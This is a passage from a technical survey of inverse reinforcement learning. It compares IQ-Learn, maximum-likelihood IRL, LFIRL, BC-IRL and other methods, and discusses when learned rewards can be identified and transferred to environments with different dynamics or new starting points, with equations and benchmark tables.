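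Averaging over next states under the training dynamics gives a reward $R(s,a)$ that can equal the true reward only if $V$ is right. Many choices of $V$ fit the demonstrations equally well, and the penalty selects one that keeps the rewards small. In the three-state world from the AIRL example, action $a$ led to the good state A and action $b$ to the bad state B. With a very weak penalty and every run starting in S, IQ-Learn assigns a reward of 0.13 to action $a$ and state A, and −0.81 to action $b$ and state B. If the two actions swap destinations, taking $a$ and landing in B is worth $0.13-0.9\times0.81=-0.60$, while taking $b$ and landing in A is worth $-0.81+0.9\times0.13=-0.69$, so the learner still chooses $a$, even though it now leads to the bad state.

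Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the rewards IQ-Learn recovers depend on the environment's dynamics and don't transfer easily. Their main results are policy scores. With one demonstration, IQ-Learn scored 5,227 on the humanoid task, compared with 5,313 for the demonstrator and 233 for GAIL. With 20 demonstrations, it matched the demonstrator on the Atari game Space Invaders after about 300,000 steps, whereas ordinary Q-learning methods need over a million.

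On the hopper, the learned reward had a correlation of 0.99 with the true one. This was measured in the original environment, so it doesn't test how the learned reward performs when an action has new consequences.

### Maximum likelihood with a guarantee

Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, keep an explicit reward network and avoid the full inner problem in another way. They look for the reward $r_\theta$ whose entropy-regularised optimal policy makes the demonstrated actions most probable:

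$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

The gradient is the discounted total of $\nabla_\theta r_\theta$ along the demonstrator's trajectories minus the total along the learner's, the same form as in Wulfmeier and colleagues' method. Zeng and colleagues improve the policy by one step before each reward update, rather than training it to completion. They then sample one trajectory from the policy and one from the demonstrations, and adjust the reward using the difference between their discounted totals.

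If the policy lags behind the reward, the gradient is wrong, so the method limits the lag by changing the reward slowly. With a reward step size proportional to $1/\sqrt K$ over $K$ rounds, the proven bounds on the policy's average lag and the average squared gradient both shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$, so reducing them tenfold takes a hundred times as many rounds.

If the reward is linear in its features, the method approaches the best possible fit, which is also the maximum causal entropy solution. If the reward is a neural network, the method is guaranteed only to reach a point where the gradient is close to zero, which may be a worse solution. The proof assumes exact action values, but the version used in the experiments estimates them with SAC and trains the policy for ten episodes between reward updates.

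Zeng and colleagues compared the methods using a single demonstration and averaged the results over six runs. They trained f-IRL, GAIL and their own method for one million environment steps on the hopper and two million on the other tasks.

| Task | Cloning | GAIL | IQ-Learn | f-IRL | Maximum likelihood, state-only | Maximum likelihood, state and action | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
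| Hopper | 20 | 2,816 | 2,981 | 3,075 | 3,090 | 3,122 | 3,593 |
| Half-cheetah | −2 | 3,302 | 4,176 | 4,376 | 4,473 | 4,087 | 5,098 |
| Walker | −14 | 1,113 | 3,961 | 4,464 | 4,380 | 4,505 | 5,344 |
| Ant | 760 | 1,154 | 4,363* | 4,572 | 4,675 | 4,984 | 5,926 |
| Humanoid | 78 | 3,016 | 5,227* | 5,244 | 5,390 | 5,241 | 5,351 |

f-IRL and maximum likelihood mostly differ by no more than the variation between runs, except on the ant. Zeng and colleagues found IQ-Learn unstable and copied the starred scores from Garg and colleagues, whose ant demonstrator scored only 4,700. GAIL's humanoid score in this table is 13 times the one Garg and colleagues report, though both used one demonstration, so a baseline's score depends heavily on who runs it. With ten demonstrations, GAIL narrowed the gap on the ant, scoring 4,234 while maximum likelihood stayed at about 5,000.

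Ni et al. and Zeng et al. both repeated the disabled-ant test, which uses a reward learned from an intact ant to train a new policy for an ant that must move without two of its legs.

| Source of the reward | Ni and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| IQ-Learn | – | −1.0 |
| AIRL | 130.3 | 130.3 |
| Maximum entropy, state-only | 145.5 | – |
| f-IRL | 141.1 | 156.5 |
| Maximum likelihood, state-only | – | 187.7 |
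| True reward | 315.5 | 320.2 |

The AIRL figure is identical to the one Fu and colleagues published, so both papers probably copied it. All the rewards that worked depend only on the state, and the best reached only 59% of the score obtained with the true reward. IQ-Learn came close to the demonstrator on the intact ant but failed on this test, as expected from the algebra.

### Starting where the demonstrator went

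Every method that trains a policy in the environment has to explore. Suppose a task offers two actions at each of 20 steps, and only one sequence reaches the goal. A learner may have to try about a million sequences, even though the demonstrations already contain the states along the right one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) proves that the number of interactions standard IRL algorithms need can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

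Their remedy is to start the learner in states from the demonstrations. Moment matching by dynamic programming (MMDP) works backwards through the task:

1. Place the learner in a state that the demonstrator occupied at the last step, try a random action and record the result. Repeat this many times.
2. Choose a policy for that step that keeps the demonstrator's lead small under every candidate reward.
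3. Go back one step and do the same, using the policies already trained to finish each run.

The number of interactions now grows only polynomially with the length of the task. A second algorithm, no-regret moment matching (NRMM), also resets the learner to demonstrated states but trains one policy for all steps. Both algorithms still train a policy against a reward chosen to expose its mistakes, so their useful output is the policy.

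The method needs an environment that can start in any chosen state. This is easy in most simulators, but *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that it is impractical for robots that are hard to place in a particular state. The paper suggests keeping the learner near the demonstrations by giving low estimated values to actions that lead away from them.

### How errors grow with the length of the task

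Resets reduce the exploration needed but can bring back compounding errors. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, and training without resets continues until the demonstrator outscores the learner by an average of at most $\varepsilon$ per step under every candidate reward. If the true reward is among the candidates, the learner's total reward over $H$ steps is at most $\varepsilon H$ below the demonstrator's. This linear bound, from a 2021 framework by Swamy and co-authors, holds because the learner trains on the states that its own mistakes lead to.

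A learner that starts each training run from the demonstrator's states lacks this protection. An early mistake can take it to states where it never practised, and Swamy and colleagues prove that its loss can grow with $\varepsilon H^2$, as it can for cloning. The linear and quadratic bounds average error over different states, so the same value of $\varepsilon$ may be harder to reach for one than for the other. Their practical algorithm, FILTER, mixes resets with ordinary starts to get some of the benefits of each. They report that it was more efficient than standard IRL on continuous control tasks.

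Resets can outperform cloning even when both have the same worst case. Suppose a road has three lanes, the bottom lane is worthless, and the demonstrator always stays in the middle. If the learner's second-step policy sometimes swerves down, a cloned first step still goes straight, because the demonstrator did. MMDP runs the later policies to the end, so its choice of first step accounts for the loss from swerving. It moves up a lane first, so that a swerve doesn't end in the bottom lane.

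Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that the loss from cloning shrinks as $H\log|\Pi|/n$ with $n$ demonstrations, which challenges the idea that only interaction can make the loss grow linearly with episode length $H$. The quadratic bound takes the error rate at each step as given. Maximising the log-probability of whole demonstrations instead limits the chance of any departure from the expert during an episode to roughly $\log|\Pi|/n$. A departure can affect at most $H$ steps, so the loss grows linearly with $H$.

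This still requires a deterministic demonstrator whose policy is among the $|\Pi|$ candidates, and $|\Pi|$ must not increase with $H$. With continuous actions, errors can grow much faster. The linear bound for interactive matching doesn't need a deterministic demonstrator, but it needs enough demonstrations, the true reward among the candidates, and a reinforcement learning algorithm that can find a good policy.

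### Matching features without training a reward

*Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (2024) aims for the benefits of interactive matching without optimising an explicit reward. The method updates the policy to bring the learner's successor features closer to the demonstrator's. Successor features are feature expectations counted from a given state and action onwards.

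A learner can match the expert's feature expectations $\mu_E$ without learning a separate reward. If it reduces $\tfrac12\|\mu_E-\mu(\pi)\|^2$ by gradient descent, where $\mu(\pi)$ denotes the feature expectations of its policy $\pi$, each step improves the policy for a reward with weights $\mu_E-\mu(\pi)$. These weights are computed directly from the current feature expectations, so there is no discriminator to train. But they shrink to zero as the learner matches the expert, which leaves no reward for training another policy.

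Matching limits the loss only if some weighted sum of the features can express the true reward. The paper acknowledges that a designer can't generally ensure this without privileged information, and its method learns the features together with the policy instead. The paper's experiments support this choice, but for a new task the designer still can't be sure that the learned features capture what the demonstrator cares about.

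### Recovering values first

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes the loop between reward and policy. Its method, LFIRL, starts with a diffusion policy, a network that learns to turn random noise into demonstrated actions by removing the noise in small steps. This network also estimates $\nabla_a\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$, the direction in which a small change to an action makes it more typical of the demonstrator. In the simplest maximum entropy model, $\log\pi_E(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$. Since $V$ doesn't depend on the action, the same estimate gives the slope of $Q$ with respect to the action.

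LFIRL then runs three stages once each:

1. Fit a $Q$ network with these slopes, and require demonstrated actions to score higher than slightly altered ones by a set margin. Estimate $V$ from the result.
2. Add an offset $b(s)$ to the values, because slopes across actions don't reveal how good a state is. Choose offsets that keep the implied rewards small and make the value zero once a task has ended, then estimate $V$ again.
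3. Fit a reward network to $Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')$.

Training needs no interaction with the environment, but it needs stored trajectories from a reference policy as well as the demonstrations.

Chen and colleagues trained new SAC policies on the final learned rewards. With 2,000 demonstrations, these policies succeeded in 98% of attempts in a small maze, 39% in a medium one and 31% in a large one. In a simulated kitchen with four subtasks and 19 demonstrations, Chen and colleagues compared methods by the average number of subtasks completed. They report that LFIRL was best or close to best in most of the maze and kitchen tests.

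For pushing a T-shaped block and turning a pen in a robot hand, they instead used the rewards to separate good trajectories from bad ones, and report that LFIRL's reward distinguished them. They also compared how each learned reward and the true reward ranked individual steps. LFIRL's rank correlation with the true reward averaged 0.85 over six tasks, compared with 0.76 for the next best method and 0.64 for IQ-Learn.

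In the kitchen environment, LFIRL took 1.9 hours, including training the diffusion policy. The fastest competitor took 3.3 hours and maximum likelihood IRL took 18.4. However, LFIRL returns only a reward, so the user still has to train a policy. Most of the competitors train one as part of their run.

The results are sensitive to the margin in the first stage. Chen and colleagues used a margin of 1, and halving or doubling it cut success in the small maze from 98% to about 60%. They could compare margins by success rate because they knew the task, but someone with only demonstrations would need another way to choose one.

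The offset is also potential shaping, since it adds $b(s)-\gamma b(s')$ to the reward. A preference for small rewards determines the offset, apart from the values at the end of a task, much as IQ-Learn's penalty does. LFIRL could therefore learn a reward that depends on the training dynamics. The fresh policies in the mazes and kitchen were trained in the original environments, where such a reward can still work well.

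## Transfer to an environment with different dynamics, since 2021

Since 2021 several groups have worked out exactly what demonstrations in one environment leave open, and which further demonstrations would settle it.

### What one environment reveals

Suppose the demonstrator follows the maximum causal entropy model with a known level of randomness, and the recordings are plentiful enough to give every action probability exactly. Solving that model's recursion for the reward, as IQ-Learn does, gives the reward in terms of the policy and the state values $V$:

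$$R(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

Cao and colleagues prove that every choice of $V$ in this formula gives a reward that produces the observed policy, and that no other rewards do. If the demonstrator is exactly optimal, more rewards fit its behaviour, because the penalty on each action it never takes could be any size. A noisy demonstrator sometimes takes worse actions, and how rarely it takes each one reveals the size of the penalty.

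With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward consists of $nk$ numbers. The policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state add up to one. The remaining $n$ numbers are the values $V(s)$.

In the two-state world, let the true reward be 1 in B and 0 in A, with a discount factor of 0.9. The demonstrator then moves from A with probability 0.711 and stays in B with the same probability. Raising both values equally only adds a constant to every reward, so the ambiguity that matters is the difference $d=V(B)-V(A)$. Here are two of the rewards that fit, with $V(A)$ set to zero:

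| State and action | Reward if $d=0$ | Reward if $d=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | −1.24 | −1.24 |
| Move from A | −0.34 | −1.24 |
| Stay in B | −0.34 | −0.24 |
| Move from B | −1.24 | −0.24 |

The right-hand column is the true reward minus 1.24. The left-hand column rewards the demonstrator's usual actions, regardless of which states they lead to. Both columns, and every other value of $d$, produce the same behaviour in this environment.

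### Adding a second environment

If the controls are swapped, so that "stay" moves the agent and "move" leaves it in place, a demonstrator who wants to be in B takes the action she used to favour only 28.9% of the time, while one who values the action itself still takes it 71.1% of the time. For any $d$, the log-odds of that action are $0.9-1.8d$. Observed log-odds of −0.9 therefore imply $d=1$, which determines the reward up to a constant.

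In general, each environment has its own policy and value function but shares the reward:

$$\log\pi_1+V_1-\gamma_1T_1V_1=\log\pi_2+V_2-\gamma_2T_2V_2$$

This gives one linear equation for each state and action, with two unknown values per state. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the equations fail to give an answer if shaping the true reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same wrong reward.

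Cao and colleagues stated this condition in a form that is hard to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with an equivalent test on the transition matrices. Two environments determine the reward up to a constant if and only if

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix}I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1}&I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\\vdots&\vdots\\I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_k}&I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}=2|\mathcal S|-1$$

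where $T^i_a$ holds the next-state probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$. There is one column for each unknown value, and the required rank is one less because no behaviour can reveal the constant. For the two-state world with swapped controls, the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0&1&-0.9\\0&0.1&-0.9&1\\1&-0.9&0.1&0\\-0.9&1&0&0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

and its rank is 3, as required. If the second environment were a copy of the first, the rank would be 2 and $d$ would stay free.

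Rolland and colleagues checked 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and five actions, and the rank was the required 35 every time. On a grid with 100 cells, observing two demonstrators was enough, one whose moves were random 20% of the time and another 40% of the time.

### Substitutes for a second environment

Two demonstrators in the same environment can also be enough if they discount the future differently. For example, a demonstrator who ignores the future reveals which actions have higher immediate rewards, and comparing her with a patient demonstrator reveals how much each next state is worth. This works if the actions lead to sufficiently different next states. Rolland and colleagues express this requirement as a rank condition on the differences between the transition matrices.

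A deadline can have the same effect. Kim and colleagues showed this in 2021 for deterministic environments, and Cao and colleagues extended it to random ones. At the last step before the deadline, only the immediate reward matters, so a demonstrator who wants to be in B has no reason to prefer either action. One step earlier, she heads for B with probability 0.711. A demonstrator who values the usual actions themselves takes them with probability 0.711 at every step. The method requires a reward that doesn't change over time, a known final reward and a deadline that is far enough away. In one three-state example, seven steps are enough.

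The third substitute is to assume a state-only reward, as in AIRL's transfer theorem. Only $d=1$ gives both actions the same reward in each state, so under this assumption one environment is enough. Cao and colleagues prove that for deterministic dynamics the assumption is sufficient exactly when AIRL's linking condition holds. If next states are random, there must also be enough distinct actions, because an environment with only one action could satisfy the linking condition even though behaviour there would reveal nothing about the reward.

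This helps settle a dispute over that condition. Zhang and colleagues offer a counterexample with three states, in which the middle state leads to all three with equal probability and each of the other two leads only to itself. Their transition matrix averages over the demonstrator's actions, so it doesn't show whether the middle state has a separate action for each destination or a single action with a random result. The demonstrator's choices reveal the reward only if there are separate actions.

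Data can sometimes rule out a state-only reward. In the two-state world, no such reward would fit if the log-odds of heading for B differed between A and B. But a demonstrator who values the usual actions produces the same data as one who values B. Assuming a state-only reward gives the wrong answer for the first demonstrator, and nothing in the data reveals the error.

### Parts of the reward that never show

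Rolland and colleagues prove that the full reward can't be identified, however many environments the learner observes, when the state contains a variable that evolves independently of everything else, including the actions. Suppose a driver's state includes the weather, which she can't influence. A bonus of 1 for every rainy minute would not change anything she does, even in a place with a different climate, so the learner can't infer the bonus from her behaviour.

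The hidden part of the reward does no harm if it can't affect behaviour in the new environment either. Rolland and colleagues therefore ask whether every reward that fits two observed environments leads to the best policy in a particular third one. This is true exactly when observing a demonstrator in the third environment wouldn't narrow the set of rewards any further. They can check this condition by computing ranks too.

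Rolland and colleagues tested this on a grid of 400 states where a randomly changing wind pushes the agent. Each demonstrator experienced a different wind pattern, and adding demonstrators reduced the ambiguity up to the fourth but not beyond. The recovered reward still differed from the true one, but a policy trained on it was optimal under a new wind pattern. They conjecture that the number of demonstrators needed depends on the number of wind directions.

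A second test used a model of a company that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. Observing companies at two levels of volatility gave a rank of 552, short of the 799 needed to identify the reward. The transfer condition nevertheless held for a third environment, where volatility was 15 times the higher of those two levels. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, they recovered it exactly.

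### How different the environments need to be

The rank condition is a pass-or-fail test that assumes perfect data. With real demonstrations, a pair of environments can pass it and still be nearly useless for recovering the reward.

Suppose the second two-state environment keeps the original controls, but half of all attempts to move fail, as on an icy road. The rank is again 3, but the log-odds of the usual action are now $0.9-0.082d$, so the two candidate rewards predict probabilities of 71.1% and 69.4% for that action. With about 2,000 recorded choices, the typical error in the estimated log-odds is 0.05. This produces an error in $d$ of 0.03 with swapped controls and 0.6 on the icy road.

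Cao and colleagues warn about this sensitivity, and Rolland and colleagues give a version of the rank test for estimated dynamics. In the two-state example, this version tolerates an error of about 0.11 in each transition matrix when the controls are swapped, but only 0.02 on the icy road.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use principal angles to measure how much two environments differ. In each environment, the changes to the reward that leave behaviour the same form a subspace, such as a line or a plane. A reward is ambiguous in both environments only along directions that the two subspaces share. The principal angles describe how far apart the subspaces are, starting with the directions that are closest together.

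The first principal angle is always zero, because adding a constant to the reward is undetectable in any environment. The second controls how well a reward learned from both environments transfers to a new one. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a larger second angle gives a better guarantee for approximately recovered rewards, and that all the angles are small when the transition probabilities are similar. In the two-state world, the second angle is 84° for the swapped controls and 2.7° for the icy road.

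### Distances between rewards

A measure of whether a recovered reward is close enough should ignore harmless differences, and which differences are harmless depends on how the reward will be used. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) classifies data sources by which changes to the reward leave the data the same, and uses of a reward by which changes leave the result the same. A data source is good enough for a use if every change to the reward that leaves the data the same also leaves the result the same.

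Potential shaping can't be identified from demonstrations in one environment, which is tolerable if the dynamics stay the same. It can be identified by comparing trajectories that start in different states, because shaping changes the return of an infinite trajectory by an amount that depends only on the starting state.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues proposed the distance EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison) in 2020. It first removes any shaping by computing

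$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are states and actions drawn independently from fixed distributions. If $R$ consists only of shaping, the result is zero. The distance between two rewards is then $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between their processed versions over a chosen set of transitions. Correlation ignores positive scaling and added constants, so the distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and at most 1.

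EPIC doesn't need the dynamics, and it bounds the value loss even when they change. But the bound is loose if the chosen transitions rarely include those that matter in the new environment. In the two-state world, with uniform distributions for $S$, $A$ and $S'$, the EPIC distance between the true reward and the reward for usual actions depends on the chosen transitions. It is 0 if they are those of the original environment, because the usual action always leads to B there. It is 0.71 if they include every combination of state, action and next state, and 1 if they are those of the swapped environment.

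STARC (standardised reward comparison) distances, which Skalse and co-authors developed later, do use the dynamics. They also ignore changes that move reward between an action's possible next states without changing its average. They then rescale both rewards to a standard size and measure the difference. This distance gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss from optimising one reward when the other is true, but it applies to only one set of dynamics. The two rewards above are at distance 0 in the original environment and at the maximum distance after the swap, so a distance of 0 in the training environment is not evidence of transfer.

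### When there is only one environment

A learner that can't observe a second environment has to add an assumption or accept the ambiguity. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) accept the ambiguity and plan for a reward centroid, which is the average of the rewards in a bounded part of the feasible set. They can compute this average from a formula, without sampling. As with Ramachandran and Amir's posterior average, the best policy for the centroid has the highest average value over the rewards in that part of the set.

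Whether an averaged reward transfers to new dynamics depends on which of the rewards consistent with the demonstrations are averaged. If the potential $V$ ranges symmetrically around zero across those rewards, it averages out, leaving a penalty for departing from the demonstrator's usual actions, which doesn't transfer.

Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use many demonstrators in one environment, each with a different reward. Their example is a city's commuters, who weigh speed, cost and crowding differently and will all choose new routes if a train line closes. Each commuter visits only a few stations, so her own trips say little about the others. The method assumes that every demonstrator's action log-odds are a weighted sum of $k$ patterns that all of them share. It has two stages:

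1. Fit the shared patterns and each demonstrator's weights to all the recorded actions.
2. Convert each pattern into a reward, then combine these rewards using each demonstrator's weights.

The second stage, which takes a lot of computation, solves $k$ problems regardless of the number of demonstrators. In tests, going from 8 to 128 demonstrators made the method take only about 1.8 times as long. With 128, it was 4 to 13 times faster than running a comparable method separately for each demonstrator. In states that a demonstrator had never visited but others had, its rewards had correlations of 0.88, 0.53 and 0.78 with the true ones in the three test environments, compared with 0.74, 0.39 and 0.18 for the separate method.

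Tran and colleagues tested transfer in a simulated recommender system by offering users less and less of their favourite genre. Their method achieved the highest returns under these changes. It did equally well when the new policies spent more time in states a user had never visited, while IQ-Learn's returns fell by 17 percentage points for every additional 10% of time there. The other two environments, a set of rooms and a motorway, did not produce a comparable shift, so this evidence comes from one simulator.

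Pooling demonstrators solves the problem of unvisited states, but not the ambiguity in $V$. Tran and colleagues remove this ambiguity by assuming they know, for every state, a fixed weighted average of the rewards for its actions. In the two-state world with equal weights, assuming an average of zero in both states would select $d=0$, the reward that fails when the controls are swapped. The correlations can't reveal this error, because Tran and colleagues apply the same normalisation to the true rewards before comparing them with the recovered ones.

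Their theorem also covers a slightly different method from the one they tested. Converting the patterns separately ignores a term that makes each demonstrator's probabilities sum to one, but they report that including it changes the recovered rewards little or not at all.

### Choosing where to collect demonstrations

If several environments are available, the learner can choose the ones that reveal most about the reward. Amin and colleagues showed in 2016 and 2017 that suitably chosen environments determine a state-only reward up to a scale factor and an additive constant, even if the demonstrator is exactly optimal.

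Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024) developed environment design, which looks for the environment where the current estimate of the reward is likely to perform worst and collects a demonstration there. In their experiments, the resulting rewards transferred better than rewards learned in randomly chosen environments and took fewer demonstrations to learn. They did not prove how many demonstrations the method needs. The method is also slow, because with 100 candidate environments, choosing one in round $k$ takes on the order of $100k$ reinforcement learning runs.

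In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) study the same choice from the perspective of a teacher who knows the true reward. The teacher can demonstrate a task, compare two trajectories, correct a trajectory or trigger an emergency stop. If the feedback is error-free and the reward is linear in known features, each response rules out the reward weights that would make the rejected behaviour better.

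The best kind of feedback depends on how much the teacher can give. In a small gridworld with a budget of five responses, demonstrations narrowed down the possible rewards the most, because each one implies that many alternatives are worse. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed them down the most, because the teacher can rank any two trajectories, even ones that start in different places. But no amount of feedback in one environment can reveal a feature weight that never makes a difference there. Larian and colleagues give an example of two grids in which a reward taught in the first works in both, but one taught in the second can fail in the first.

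Their algorithm lists every constraint on the reward that the available environments could reveal. It repeatedly adds the environment that reveals the most new constraints, then chooses responses within the selected environments in the same way. In 6-by-6 gridworlds, rewards taught this way gave zero value loss in ten unseen layouts, for every kind of feedback, and in a second domain with lava to avoid, the loss was close to zero. Spreading the same number of responses randomly over the environments left clear losses in both domains, which shows how much the choice of environments matters. However, a teacher needs the true reward to generate the lists of constraints, so a learner couldn't run this algorithm alone.

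### Active choice of dynamics

Villin and colleagues let the learner choose the environments for the demonstrations and prove how quickly the error falls. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the demonstrator follows the causal entropy model with known randomness. In each round, the learner picks one environment from a finite set with known dynamics and receives $m$ demonstrations.

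The method measures how much information an environment provides about each combination of feature weights. If a small change in that combination would noticeably change the best noisy policy, a few demonstrations reveal a lot about it. If the policy would stay the same, as it does under potential shaping, demonstrations in that environment reveal nothing about it. There are two phases:

1. In the warm-up phase, cycle through all the environments until the estimate of the reward is reliable enough to guide the choice.
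2. In the active phase, pick the environment that would add the most information to what the learner already has, collect demonstrations there and update the estimate.

After $n$ rounds, the largest value loss in any environment in the set shrinks in proportion to $1/(nm)$, apart from logarithmic factors, so doubling the number of rounds roughly halves it. The value loss shrinks faster than the error in the reward, which shrinks as $1/\sqrt{nm}$, because near the optimum the loss depends on the square of that error. The guarantee holds only if the warm-up takes up at most half the rounds and $m$ is not too large.

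The number of available environments affects the length of the warm-up but not the rate afterwards. Cycling through them indefinitely has a weaker guarantee because it keeps returning to environments that provide no new information. For an environment outside the set, the bound has a second term that more demonstrations can't reduce. This term covers the parts of the reward that matter in that environment but can't be learned from any available one.

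In one experiment, Villin and colleagues generated sets of ten environments with 20 states each. In some sets every pair differed by a similar amount, while in others the differences varied widely. After 100 demonstrations, they measured the worst value loss over 1,000 unseen environments. The IRL methods and GAIL trained a new policy for each environment, while the two imitation methods kept their old one.

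| Method | Evenly different environments | Unevenly different environments |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice without the warm-up | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| Active choice, both phases | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| Environment design | 0.033 | 0.165 |
| Cycling through all environments | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| IRL in one environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| GAIL in one environment | 0.266 | 0.961 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 0.151 | 0.200 |
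| Robust imitation in several environments | 0.049 | 0.245 |

When the environments differed evenly, observing several of them mattered far more than the method of choosing them. The method made a larger difference when they differed unevenly. With only one environment, IRL did worse than behavioural cloning in both tests, even though it trained a new policy each time. GAIL did worst, as expected, since its discriminator's reward depends on the policy it trained against.

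The largest saving came in a set of 100 small mazes with randomly placed walls, where active choice without the warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to reach the performance that cycling reached with 100. The theorem doesn't cover this version. The two-phase version took about 60 demonstrations to catch up with it. The required length of the warm-up depends on the unknown reward, so Villin and colleagues set it to a third of the budget.

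The learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. A demonstrator who can't reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that the reward is the same in all the cells she can reach. A demonstration in such a maze can therefore be more useful than another one in which she reaches a goal.

### Neural rewards and human demonstrators

The sample guarantees do not extend to a neural reward trained on camera images. Villin and colleagues assume that the designer already has the right features, and their experiments give every state and action its own feature, which is possible only in small worlds. They suggest using the last hidden layer of a neural network as the features, but the guarantee would then depend on whether those features still describe what matters in a new environment. Tran and colleagues use neural networks on their motorway task, but their theorem covers only finite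 worlds with known dynamics.

The theorems also assume that the demonstrator adapts fully to each environment. If a driver keeps her old habits in the car with swapped controls, taking her usual action 71% of the time, the two-environment calculation gives $d=0$, so she appears to value the action itself. If she adapts but is twice as erratic in the unfamiliar car, the log-odds are −0.45 and the calculation gives $d=0.75$, which mixes her real preference with a spurious one.

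Rolland and colleagues show that their results hold for a wider family of noise models than the entropy-based one, but say it is an open question whether any of these describes people better. Villin and colleagues prove that when a demonstrator departs from their model, the added error is proportional to the reward she loses by doing so. In all these groups' experiments, the demonstrators were simulated and knew the dynamics of every environment they acted in.

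## Training from new starting points and goals, since 2023

A driver who starts halfway along a slip road faces the same dynamics as one who starts at the beginning, so a correct reward should train a good policy from either place. But it is hard to learn a reward that is informative in states the demonstrators never visited. Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *BC-IRL* that maximum entropy methods fail at this because they overfit the reward to the demonstrated states.

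Their criticism follows from the gradient that these methods share, which depends on the difference between how often the demonstrator and the learner visit each state. In a state that neither visits, the difference is zero, and the reward there depends on how the neural network extrapolates. The learned reward can therefore be high along the demonstrated paths and low and nearly constant everywhere else. A hand-designed feature such as distance to the goal would extend the reward to new places, so the criticism mainly applies to neural rewards learned without such features.

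### Learning the reward through the policy update

BC-IRL judges a reward by what it does to the policy. The reward $R_\psi(s)$ and the policy $\pi_\theta$ are both neural networks, and training repeats three steps:

1. Run the policy and improve it slightly under the current reward, which changes its parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta'$.
2. Compare the updated policy's actions with the demonstrator's in the demonstrated states.
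3. Work out how a small change in the reward would have altered the policy update, and change the reward so that the next comparison comes out better.

In symbols, with $J$ for the expected return and $\alpha$ for the step size,

$$\theta'=\theta+\alpha\nabla_\theta J(\theta;R_\psi),\qquad L(\psi)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[(\pi_{\theta'}(s)-a)^2\big],\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial\psi}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta'}\,\frac{\partial\theta'}{\partial\psi}$$

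The loss is that of behavioural cloning, but it changes only the reward. The policy still learns by reinforcement learning.

Suppose an agent at position 0 makes one move of length $\theta$, the demonstrator moves to 1, and the reward is $-(x-c)^2$ with an unknown peak $c$. With $\theta=0$, $c=0.2$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the policy update gives $\theta'=0.04$, far short of 1. A higher $c$ would have moved the policy closer to 1, so the gradient raises $c$. With small enough steps, both $\theta$ and $c$ settle at 1.

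The policy update uses states that the learner reaches while exploring, so the reward has to be useful in those states too. This requirement disappears once the policy matches the demonstrator. A flat reward would then leave the policy unchanged and keep the loss low, but it couldn't train a new policy. A reward that can train a new policy has to get its shape from earlier in training, when it was guiding a poor policy.

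The method also requires a policy update that can be differentiated with respect to the reward, which rules out algorithms such as SAC that use the reward only to train a value estimate. Szot and colleagues used PPO.

### A point that has to reach the centre

In their simplest test, Szot and colleagues used a point that had to reach the centre of a plane. The four demonstrations started from the corners and lasted five steps each. The researchers then trained new policies on each learned reward, once from the original starting areas and once from areas that didn't overlap them. The table gives the final squared distance to the goal, averaged over three runs.

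| Source of the reward | Policy trained with the reward | New policy, original starts | New policy, unseen starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 ± 0.01 |
| Exact maximum entropy | – | 0.30 | 0.36 ± 0.62 |
| AIRL | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.53 ± 0.78 |
| f-IRL | 0.07 | 0.08 | 1.04 ± 0.15 |
| Guided cost learning | 0.00 | 2.07 | 1.60 ± 0.08 |

BC-IRL's reward was shaped like a bowl centred on the goal, while AIRL's formed an X along the four demonstrations. The f-IRL result most clearly supports the claim of overfitting, because its reward worked from the original starting points but failed from the new ones. Guided cost learning failed from both, so its problem was not specific to new starting points. Exact maximum entropy did almost equally well from both.

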